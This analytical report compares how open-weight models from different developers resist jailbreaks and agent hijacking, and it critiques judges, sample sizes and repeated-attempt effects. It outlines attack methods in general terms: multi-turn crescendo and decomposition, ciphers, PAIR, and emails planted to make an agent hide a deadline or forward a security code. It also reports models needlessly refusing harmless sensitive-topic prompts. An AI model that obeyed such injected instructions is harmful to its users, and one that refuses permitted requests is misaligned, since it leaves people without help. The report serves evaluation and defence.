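In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) give a clear example of a ranking that depends on the judge. They sent each of seven open-weight models 250 prompts, with 50 each of direct requests, roleplay, hypothetical framing, commands to override the rules, and disguised text such as ciphers.

Two judges scored every reply. A rule-based judge counted a reply as a success if it was at least 50 characters long and contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A content judge, Microsoft's Phi-4-14B, labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The main results count harmful and partly harmful replies as successes.

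| Model | Developer | Rule-based judge | Content judge: harmful or partly harmful | Content judge: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | Google | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Meta | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
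| Phi-4-14B | Microsoft | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest model under the rule-based judge, while Mistral-7B was clearly the weakest under the content judge. If only fully harmful replies count, Llama-3.1-8B did best, with one such reply in 250.

Much of the difference arose because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so the rule-based judge missed refusals such as "I can’t" when a model wrote them with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 apparent successes were refusals of this kind. Without them, its rate would be about 21%, close to the 16.8% for Llama-3-8B. The content judge found no significant difference between the two models, whereas the rule-based results had made Meta's newer model seem much less safe than its predecessor.

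The content judge's ranking is also uncertain. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated the judge against human labels, and an early check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge read only the first 500 characters of each reply. It runs on Phi-4-14B and also graded that model's replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour text from their own model. Niloy and Rahaman saw the judge's results before deciding to count partly harmful replies, and they collected only one reply per prompt. Mistral-7B's lead is large enough to allow for some error, but the differences among the middle models may be too small.

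Nguyen and colleagues' study of benchmark practice had a more reassuring result for comparisons between models. They ran eight attacks on 50 requests against three small models and scored the replies by keyword matching, with a trained classifier and with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The rankings of the attacks changed completely. Persuasive prompts, for example, averaged 6.7% under the classifier but 52.7% under the Qwen3 judge, the highest of the eight. The models, however, stayed in the same order when averaged over all the attacks:

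| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 was 29 points under keyword matching and 3 under the classifier, so two scoring methods may rank models in the same order and still disagree widely about how much they differ. The team didn't validate the Qwen3 judge separately or repeat the whole experiment, and the same Qwen3 model also helped write or select prompts for some of the attacks.

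### What happens when an attacker tries again

Two models with the same success rate on one attempt can have very different rates after repeated attempts. Suppose each of 100 requests has an independent 5% chance of succeeding against Model A on every attempt. Against Model B, the same 5 requests always succeed and the other 95 never do. Both models score 5% on a single attempt. After ten attempts per request, the expected share of requests that have succeeded at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, for Model A and still 5% for Model B. After 100 attempts, Model A's is over 99%.

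Real models usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success chances across requests with a standard statistical curve, the beta distribution. For a large number of attempts, N, this gives a simple rule:

share of requests that have not yet succeeded ≈ k × N^(−a)

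The constants k and a depend on how the chances are spread, and the success rate climbs faster when a is larger. With a = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the share of requests that have not succeeded.

Feng and colleagues compared attacks over repeated attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals succeeded less often on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that triggers a harmful answer. By 15 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than ADV-LLM, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The researchers also predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Testers may therefore be able to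 estimate the effect of heavy repetition without running all the attempts, but the constants fitted for each prediction apply only to that particular attack, model, judge and set of requests.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make an error. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies about 39.5% of the time. In their test of 100 undisguised attempts per request on Llama 2, the success rate was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the trained classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. Schwinn and colleagues saw a similar problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after they corrected for false positives.

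### How many requests a test needs

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only a sample of the possible requests. For a rate p measured on n independent requests, the standard error, which describes the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error. These are the margins when the rate is 20%:

| Requests per model | Margin for one model's rate | Margin for the difference between two models |
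|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points |

With 100 requests per model, two equally robust models could easily produce measured rates of 20% and 28%. With 1,000 per model, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. If both models receive the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request, which usually reduces the margin of error. The number of prompts can overstate how much information a test provides. Bin Safi's 900 prompts, for example, were 100 requests in nine disguises each, so they contain less information than 900 separate requests.

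Very small tests can still reveal very large effects. Niloy and Rahaman tested several defences on 20 prompts per model. Adding a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the number of successful attacks from 10 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Having the model reword each prompt before answering also cut the number from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B it rose from 10 to 12, an increase that chance could easily explain. All of these counts come from the flawed rule-based judge, so even the large drops are provisional.

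A larger sample does not correct a judge's bias. In the earlier example, where the judge produced rates of 19.6% and 27.6% for equally robust models, testing 1,000 requests would make the false difference look more convincing.

### Conditions for comparing developers

A comparison between two developers' models should meet these conditions:

1. The tester defines success and applies the same definition to both models. Non-refusals, compliance and useful detail need separate figures.
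2. Both models face the same requests, or equally difficult samples of the same kinds of request. Answering them must really count as harmful under the stated definition.
3. The attacker has the same access and the same budget of attempts, conversation turns and computing power against each model. An adaptive attack may end up using different prompts for each one.
4. The two models run in comparable configurations. If one has its developer's filters switched on and the other has none, the result compares two products rather than two models.
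5. People check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model and each type of attack, and the tester reports both kinds of error.
6. The tester states how many attempts each figure allows and, if attackers could realistically try again, gives results for several numbers of attempts.
7. The test includes enough separate requests for the difference between the models to exceed its margin of error.

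If the tester saved every reply, someone else can rescore them with a new definition of success or a better judge. A test that gave one model a single attempt and the other a hundred is harder to fix and usually needs repeating, unless the tester kept the result of each attempt.

A study that doesn't meet a condition for comparing two rates can still be useful if the gap it finds is too large for the flaw to explain. For example, if a judge is equally sensitive for two models but its false-positive rates differ by ten points, the false gap on a single attempt is at most ten points. That could explain scores of 28% and 20%, but not 90% and 10%.

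## Jailbreak results by developer

The two broadest comparisons of open-weight models both fail to meet some of these conditions, but many of the gaps they found are too large for these flaws to explain. In both, OpenAI's gpt-oss models resist jailbreaks well and Meta's Llama 3.3 resists them poorly. Their results conflict for Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's smallest models. Alibaba's Qwen3 was among the weakest models in the 2025 study, while its successor, Qwen3.5, ranked first in the 2026 study.

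### Cisco's test of eight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested one model from each of eight developers. For the single-turn test, they sent each model the same 1,024 prompts, drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. An attack succeeded if the model produced harmful content, revealed private information such as its system prompt, or otherwise broke its restrictions.

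For the multi-turn test, an attacker model pursued 96 malicious aims in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns, adapting its messages to the replies. It tried five strategies for each aim:

- Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually.
- Information decomposition asks for the pieces of a harmful answer separately, then has the model put them together.
- Role-play gives the model a character to act out.
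- Contextual ambiguity hides the purpose of a request behind vague or misleading context.
- Refusal reframe answers a refusal by presenting the same request in a different light.

A conversation counted as a success if the attacker achieved its aim.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 5 | 1 |
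| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.42% | 48.36% | 3 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 8 | 8 |

Attack success rates on single prompts are fairly similar across the models. With 1,024 prompts per model, chance could explain differences of two or three points, so the order of models with similar rates means little. The models differ more in conversations, where the attacker succeeded at most 54% of the time against Gemma, gpt-oss, GLM and Phi-4, and at least 80% of the time against the other four.

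Someone who picks a model from the single-turn results alone could choose poorly. Qwen3-32B looked slightly better than Gemma-3-1B on single prompts, but in conversation the attacker succeeded against Qwen more than three times as often as against Gemma. Phi-4 tied with gpt-oss-20b on single prompts but did 15 points worse in conversation. Mistral Large-2 came last in both tests, though it dates from July 2024 and is more than a year older than gpt-oss.

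The split holds under every strategy. The lowest success rate in the weaker group was 71% (role-play against DeepSeek), and the highest in the stronger group was 61% (refusal reframe against Phi-4). Gemma had the lowest rate under all five strategies, and gpt-oss-20b had the second lowest.

Refusal reframe was the least successful strategy against Mistral, Llama and Qwen, but the most successful against Phi-4, gpt-oss and Gemma. This may be because models that refuse more often give the attacker more refusals to reframe. A developer improving one of the stronger models could therefore start with how it responds when a user argues with a refusal.

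### How much the Cisco figures can support

The number of conversations per model is unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 per model. But Mistral's rate of 92.78% is only possible with at least 97 attempts. Trying five strategies on 96 aims would take 480 conversations for one model, so 499 may be the number per model. In that case, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be about ±4 points. With 62 conversations, it would be about ±12 points, and the two groups would still be clearly separated.

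A larger concern is that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by the time of the test, acted as both the attacker and the judge. A stronger attacker would probably have succeeded more often, and might have closed some of the gaps between models. The judge may also have made different errors with different models, as Schwinn and colleagues found with other judges. Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and false negatives but don't measure either. The judge's errors would have to differ greatly between Phi-4 and DeepSeek to create the 25-point gap between them. A much smaller difference would reverse the order of Qwen and Llama, which are less than a point apart.

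Gemma's first place calls for particular caution because the model has only one billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama 3.3. A model that small may withstand an attack because it loses track of a long conversation or writes an answer too poor to achieve the attacker's aim. Chang and colleagues instead credit Google's attention to safety, but their test can't separate the two explanations because it includes no larger Gemma model.

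They also describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, though in their own results the ratio ranges from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The conversational format doesn't account for all of this difference, because an attacker with 5 to 10 turns gets several chances to succeed, while each single-turn prompt got one, and the two tests didn't use the same requests.

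Multi-turn attacks don't always succeed more often than single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversation, but the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from 64% to 29%, and two other Nova models also had lower rates in conversation. The researchers had deliberately included single prompts with high success rates, so the size and even the direction of the gap can depend on how effective the single prompts are.

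Averaging the two rates can hide a serious weakness. Cisco's public leaderboard gives equal weight to resistance in each test, according to a blog post by Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley. Under that formula, Qwen3-32B's 2025 results would score about 51 out of 100. Cisco labels that score "fair" (50 to 69), even though the attacker succeeded in 86% of its conversations with the model.

Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because Cisco keeps its prompts private. Cisco also sells products that protect AI models, and its report recommends that companies buy this kind of protection. Cisco therefore has a reason to emphasise how vulnerable models are in general, but no obvious reason to favour one developer over another. This makes its commercial interest less of a problem for the comparison between models than for the report's claims about overall vulnerability.

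### aiXamine's jailbreak scores

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran a much wider comparison at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. They put 121 open and closed models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Three of the tests measure resistance to jailbreaks, using requests from AdvBench:

- Jailbroken wraps the request in manipulative instructions or roleplay.
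- Cipher encodes it, for example in Base64 or a substitution cipher.
- PAIR is the adaptive attack that Chao and colleagues ran on Vicuna and Llama 2.

A model's jailbreak score is the average of its three results. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more resistance, the opposite of an attack success rate. These are the scores for the main open-weight families:

| Model | Developer | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Jailbreak score |
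|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 88.0 | 99.8 | 88.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma4-31B | Google | 47.0 | 98.3 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 10.0 | 96.4 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama4-17B-16E | Meta | not listed | not listed | not listed | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 11.1 | 83.1 | 61.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Meta | 2.0 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 47.8 |

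Most of the spread in scores comes from PAIR. Without it, the models with listed results would stay in the same order, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores would shrink from 52 points to 29. Phi-4 resisted almost all of the Jailbroken prompts, as Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss did, but PAIR succeeded against it 90% of the time. Its overall score of 57 is therefore a poor guide to how often it blocks either kind of attack.

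This unevenness is common. Deniz and colleagues compared each model's best and worst results within each test, such as across different ciphers. In the jailbreak tests, the gap averaged 47 points, the largest of the nine areas they measured.

The team ran every open-weight model on its own machines except DeepSeek-R1, which it accessed through an API. It set the temperature to zero and sent each prompt once. gpt-oss-120b judged every test that lacked its own judge, which appears to include all three jailbreak tests, so it would have graded its own replies. When the team rescored all 46 tests with Google's Gemma3-27B, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. This makes bias from a single judge less likely, but both judges could make the same mistakes, and the correlation covers all nine areas, not just jailbreaks.

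### Changes between generations and the cost in refusals

A developer's newest model doesn't always resist jailbreaks better than the previous one. Google's large Gemma models scored 67.0, 48.0 and then 73.6 over three generations. Deniz and colleagues also measured how often models answer harmless requests. They averaged four tests into a second score, and a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

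| Model | Developer | Jailbreak score | Harmless-request score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | Google | 67.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | Google | 48.0 | 94.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | Google | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | Google | 49.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Google | 52.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Meta | 55.4 | 90.3 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Meta | 47.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama4-17B-16E | Meta | 56.4 | 94.0 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 56.8 | 86.3 |
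| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 51.8 | 91.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 91.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 99.5 | 79.6 |

When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, its large model became much easier to jailbreak and much more willing to answer harmless requests. Gemma 4 partly reversed both changes. Meta's models stayed willing to answer harmless requests, and none of the three in the table has a jailbreak score above 57.

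Across all the models, those that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the two scores is moderate, at −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20), and accounts for about 15% of the variation in either score. It doesn't prove that developers must accept more refusals of harmless requests to improve jailbreak resistance. Gemma4-31B beats Gemma2-27B on both scores, as Qwen3.5-27B does gpt-oss-120b.

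The needless refusals are concentrated in requests that sound dangerous. On OKTest, a set of clearly harmless prompts, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B, Phi-4 and Llama3.3-70B all scored at least 93%. OR-Bench uses harmless prompts about topics such as deception, violence and self-harm, and there the same models scored very differently:

| Model | OR-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 95.0% |
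| Phi-4 | 62.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.8% |

This may hardly matter for a shop's help page, since few customers ask about such things. But a charity that runs a mental health service could find gpt-oss-120b frustrating, because it may refuse to answer the people the service exists to help. The charity might reasonably prefer a model with a lower jailbreak score and add its own filters.

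### Where the two studies agree and disagree

Four models appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison. In this table, the aiXamine scores are subtracted from 100, so a lower number is better in every column.

| Model | Chang and colleagues, single-turn | Chang and colleagues, multi-turn | Deniz and colleagues, all three tests | Deniz and colleagues, PAIR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 28% |
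| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 43.2% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 46.5% | not listed |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 52.2% | 98% |

gpt-oss-20b ranked first or second for robustness in every column and Llama 3.3 ranked last, even though the two studies used different prompts, attackers and judges. A quirk of one test is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The attacker succeeded against Llama more than twice as often as against gpt-oss in Cisco's conversations and under PAIR.

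Assessments of Phi-4 disagree mostly because they count different attacks. Phi-4 does well against fixed prompts, so it ties for first place in Cisco's single-turn test and scores 96 on Jailbroken. It does much worse against attacks that adapt, such as PAIR and Cisco's multi-turn attacker. PAIR's higher success rate doesn't necessarily make it the stronger method, because the number of attempts per request may have differed.

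Gemma-3-1B's results are harder to explain. It had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's conversations, but its aiXamine result is close to Llama's. The studies define success differently, which may account for some of the gap. Cisco's attacker had to achieve its aim by the end of the conversation, while aiXamine counts any output that breaks the rule under test. A small model that gives a clumsy but harmful reply could pass Cisco's test and fail aiXamine's.

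*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also found a small Gemma model weak. It tested several models with fixed jailbreak templates and scored the replies with StrongREJECT's judge. The templates succeeded 73.5% of the time against Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 12.2% against gpt-oss-20b and 30.0% against Phi-4-reasoning, a relative of Phi-4. With roughly 100 requests per model, these rates have margins of up to ten points, so the gap between Gemma and gpt-oss is far too large to be chance. Gemma-4-E4B is newer and larger than the Gemma model Cisco tested, but its result is another reason not to generalize from Cisco's ranking to all of Google's small models.

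The studies tested different generations of Qwen, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Cisco's attacker succeeded in 86% of conversations with Qwen3-32B, while Qwen3.5-27B withstood 99% of PAIR attacks in aiXamine. Either Alibaba greatly improved robustness between the two generations, or the aiXamine tests missed weaknesses that other attacks would have found.

### Thirteen attacks on five open-weight models

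Xu and colleagues used a wider range of attacks, which makes their study a useful check. They ran 13 attacks on ten models, five of them open-weight, with 200 HarmBench requests per attack. GPT-4o and Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, classified the replies, and computer science students decided the cases where the two models differed.

The table gives the average success rate and the results for four of the attacks. ActorBreaker attacks through conversation, GPTFuzzer mutates ready-made templates, and LLM-Adaptive searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

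| Model | Average of 13 attacks | PAIR | ActorBreaker | GPTFuzzer | LLM-Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 79.5% | 76.0% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 54.0% | 69.5% | 88.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 37.0% | 68.0% | 23.0% | 97.0% |

On average, Llama-3-8B was clearly the most robust of the five models, but its advantage disappeared against LLM-Adaptive, which broke every model at least 91% of the time. Against Llama-3-8B, LLM-Adaptive used an average of about 444,000 tokens (fragments of text) per request. CodeAttacker, which disguises the request as a programming task, used only about 900 and still succeeded 57.5% of the time.

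Xu and colleagues also wrote new requests that overlap little with HarmBench, in case developers had trained on that public set. Their published rates for the new requests average about 61% for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, 59% for Mistral-7B, 52% for Qwen2.5-7B and 36% for Llama-3-8B. The overall pattern is almost the same as on HarmBench.

Results for single attacks are much less stable. GPTFuzzer's success rate against DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% on HarmBench to 12% on the new requests. PAIR's success rate against Mistral-7B on HarmBench is 79.5% in one of the paper's tables and 96% in another. An average over many attacks is therefore a safer way to compare developers than any one attack, although it still depends on which attacks the testers choose.

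All three studies found DeepSeek models fairly easy to jailbreak, though each tested a different version. Mistral's models came last in Cisco's test and had the highest average in this one by a tiny margin. Meta's Llama-3-8B did best among these five, but Llama 3.3-70B did badly in both of the broader studies, so a good result for one Meta model is weak evidence about another.

### Whether Qwen3.5's scores would survive stronger attacks

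All five Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters had near-perfect scores, between 98.6 and 99.5. Weak attacks alone can't explain these scores, because the same PAIR test succeeded 98% of the time against Llama 3.3 and 90% against Phi-4.

One possible explanation is that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on similar attacks, since all three methods and the AdvBench requests had been public for years. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such exposure by training Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench. The average success rate of the 13 attacks fell from about 60% to 32% on HarmBench. It also fell by 26 points on the new requests, so the models had learned more than the specific HarmBench questions. Exposure can therefore greatly improve robustness, but in this experiment the models still fell far short of Qwen3.5's scores.

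The cap on reply length in aiXamine may also have inflated the scores. Deniz and colleagues limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and Qwen3.5 can reason at length before it answers. If it reached the limit while still reasoning, the judge might have counted the attack as a failure because the reply contained no harmful answer, even if the model would have gone on to comply.

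Some of Qwen3.5's other results fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-27B scored at least 98.8% in seven of aiXamine's nine tests that use harmful or offensive prompts. The other two use automated filters to check the reply for toxic or otherwise harmful language, and it scored 42% and 31% on them. Phi-4 scored over 98% on both. If the recorded replies included Qwen's reasoning, and the reasoning quoted the offensive prompt, the filters might have flagged the quoted text.

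The jailbreak score also jumps from 62.8 for Qwen3.5-2B to 98.6 for Qwen3.5-4B, while the average for the nine tests of harmful or offensive prompts drops from 96.3 to 85.2. A change in how much reasoning the model writes could produce both effects, whereas it would be odd for a model to become much safer and much more toxic at once. This evidence is circumstantial. The simplest way to check would be to read the replies or repeat the tests with a higher limit.

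Reasoning may also make a model safer. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88% to 43%. But reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. The PAIR attack succeeded 89% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers.

The previous generation of Qwen models was more vulnerable to a trained attacker than to fixed templates. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fixed templates succeeded against Qwen3-8B 62.6% of the time. An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for prompts that worked, succeeded on all 100 requests. Against the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate rose from 63.2% with templates to 100% with the trained attacker.

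A model that resists fixed templates sometimes resists a trained attacker too. After the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the extra training named in the paper's title, both the templates and the trained attacker failed every time. The same training worked less well on Qwen3-1.7B, where the templates succeeded 2.4% of the time and the trained attacker 14%. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked did not hold up. A model with a near-perfect score against known attacks may or may not withstand stronger ones, and these experiments on Qwen3 don't show whether Qwen3.5 would.

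The aiXamine results are good evidence that the three older attacks rarely get a harmful answer from Qwen3.5 within 2,048 tokens. They are much weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker trained specifically against it, or one who builds up to a request over a long conversation, as Cisco's did. They also provide little evidence about the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Google's large Gemma models lost 19 points from one generation to the next, so a buyer would need to test the new model separately.

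## Agent hijacking results by developer

A model's jailbreak results poorly predict how easily someone can hijack it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models resisted jailbreaks well in both broad comparisons. But in a test from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one standard message, planted in data such as emails, hijacked gpt-oss-120b about a third of the time. The same message almost never worked on several models that refuse fewer harmful requests.

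### How a hijacking test works

In a hijacking test, the tester gives an agent an ordinary task and hides an attacker's instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, a calendar entry or a document. AgentDojo, a widely used framework from ETH Zurich, provides the agent with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack messages or banking. Each scenario pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the action the attacker wants.

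*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent for a summary of urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent obeys, the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the agent.

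Scoring hijacking is usually simpler than scoring jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the agent marked the email as read. The tester should also record how often the agent completes the user's task (its utility), because an agent that does nothing is very hard to hijack.

The choice of attack can greatly change the result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 on Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used to develop it. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five injection tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

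### Why jailbreak resistance doesn't carry over

To refuse a jailbreak, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful. In a hijacking attack, the request is often harmless in itself, such as to forward a file or mark an email as read, and is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it. The model therefore has to keep track of who gave each instruction. This is difficult because agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data in a single combined input, as CAISI explains. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons may not improve this skill.

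Reflection AI, an American company, measured both properties in the same set of open-weight models, including its own Beam. It released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). The two hijacking tests, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, adapt public benchmarks to Reflection's agent software, Mirror. Each model faced 949 attacks in MirrorDojo and 560 in MirrorDyn. Each attack planted a message, written as if it came from the user, with instructions to complete the attacker's goal first, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address.

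The last column below comes from a separate test of harmful requests in conversation, about half of them in adversarial conversations. It shows how often the model refused or offered safer help instead, averaged over up to 15 categories of harm.

| Model | MirrorDojo ASR | MirrorDyn ASR | Harmful requests refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 75% |
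| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 2.3% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 4.6% | 81% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% | 86% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 38.6% | 84% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% | 79% |

The two models with the highest hijacking rates on MirrorDojo, gpt-oss-120b and Inkling 1T, refused more often than the five with the lowest. DeepSeek V4 Flash did badly on both hijacking and refusal, so the two kinds of robustness don't always trade off. DeepSeek's three models differ from one another almost as much as most of the developers do. V4 Flash fell for nearly one in five messages on MirrorDojo, while V4.1 Flash fell for none.

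Reflection AI's own model, Beam, came eighth out of eleven on MirrorDojo, so bias towards it is a minor worry. Nemotron 3 Ultra's low hijacking rates are less impressive than they look, because it completed only 61% of user tasks on MirrorDojo and 22% on MirrorDyn even without an attack. Reflection AI acknowledges that the model avoided hijacking partly by not acting.

The bigger limitation is that every attack used the same fixed message, which AgentDojo had already made public. This favours newer models over gpt-oss, as old jailbreak lists do. Zero successes in 949 attempts would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.3%, but that estimate applies only to this message in these scenarios.

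A deployer can also remove much of the gap between models with a few lines of text. When Reflection added a standing instruction to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any commands in them, Inkling's hijacking rate on MirrorDojo fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, gpt-oss-120b's from 32.5% to 5.2%, and Beam's from 3.1% to 0.3%. No model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by more than about five points. A determined attacker would try to get around the instruction, but the injected message in this test was not written to do so.

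### What happened when the attacks adapted

Beam did worse against an adaptive attacker. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, to attack the model with Shade, an automated attacker trained on techniques that include real attacks. Shade made up to 200 attempts at each of 85 recorded agent tasks. Individual attempts seldom succeeded, but repeated attempts could hijack Beam in most of the tasks. A low success rate per attempt may therefore offer little protection if the attacker can keep sending emails.

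CAISI has published two sets of hijacking results for Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents running on DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation.

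A ratio like this doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%, but a deployer would view them very differently. Of the American models in the evaluation, only OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight, while GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 were closed.

By July 2026, CAISI had reported a much better result for a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the model on HijackEval, its private simulated-workplace benchmark, using four attacker tasks, each delivered by email, calendar entry and document. Even the most effective of CAISI's 31 public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2.

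CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, trying one new attack per round. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, which came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but fewer than the closed US models. The closed models had their developers' filters switched on, which may account for some of their lead.

This second test used only one attacker task and one route, so it can't show whether GLM-5.2 would do as well if the attacker had a different goal or used a different kind of data. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, which seems about right.

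The 2025 and 2026 results don't show how much Chinese models improved in between, because they cover models from different developers, which CAISI compared with different American models.

### The two Gray Swan competitions

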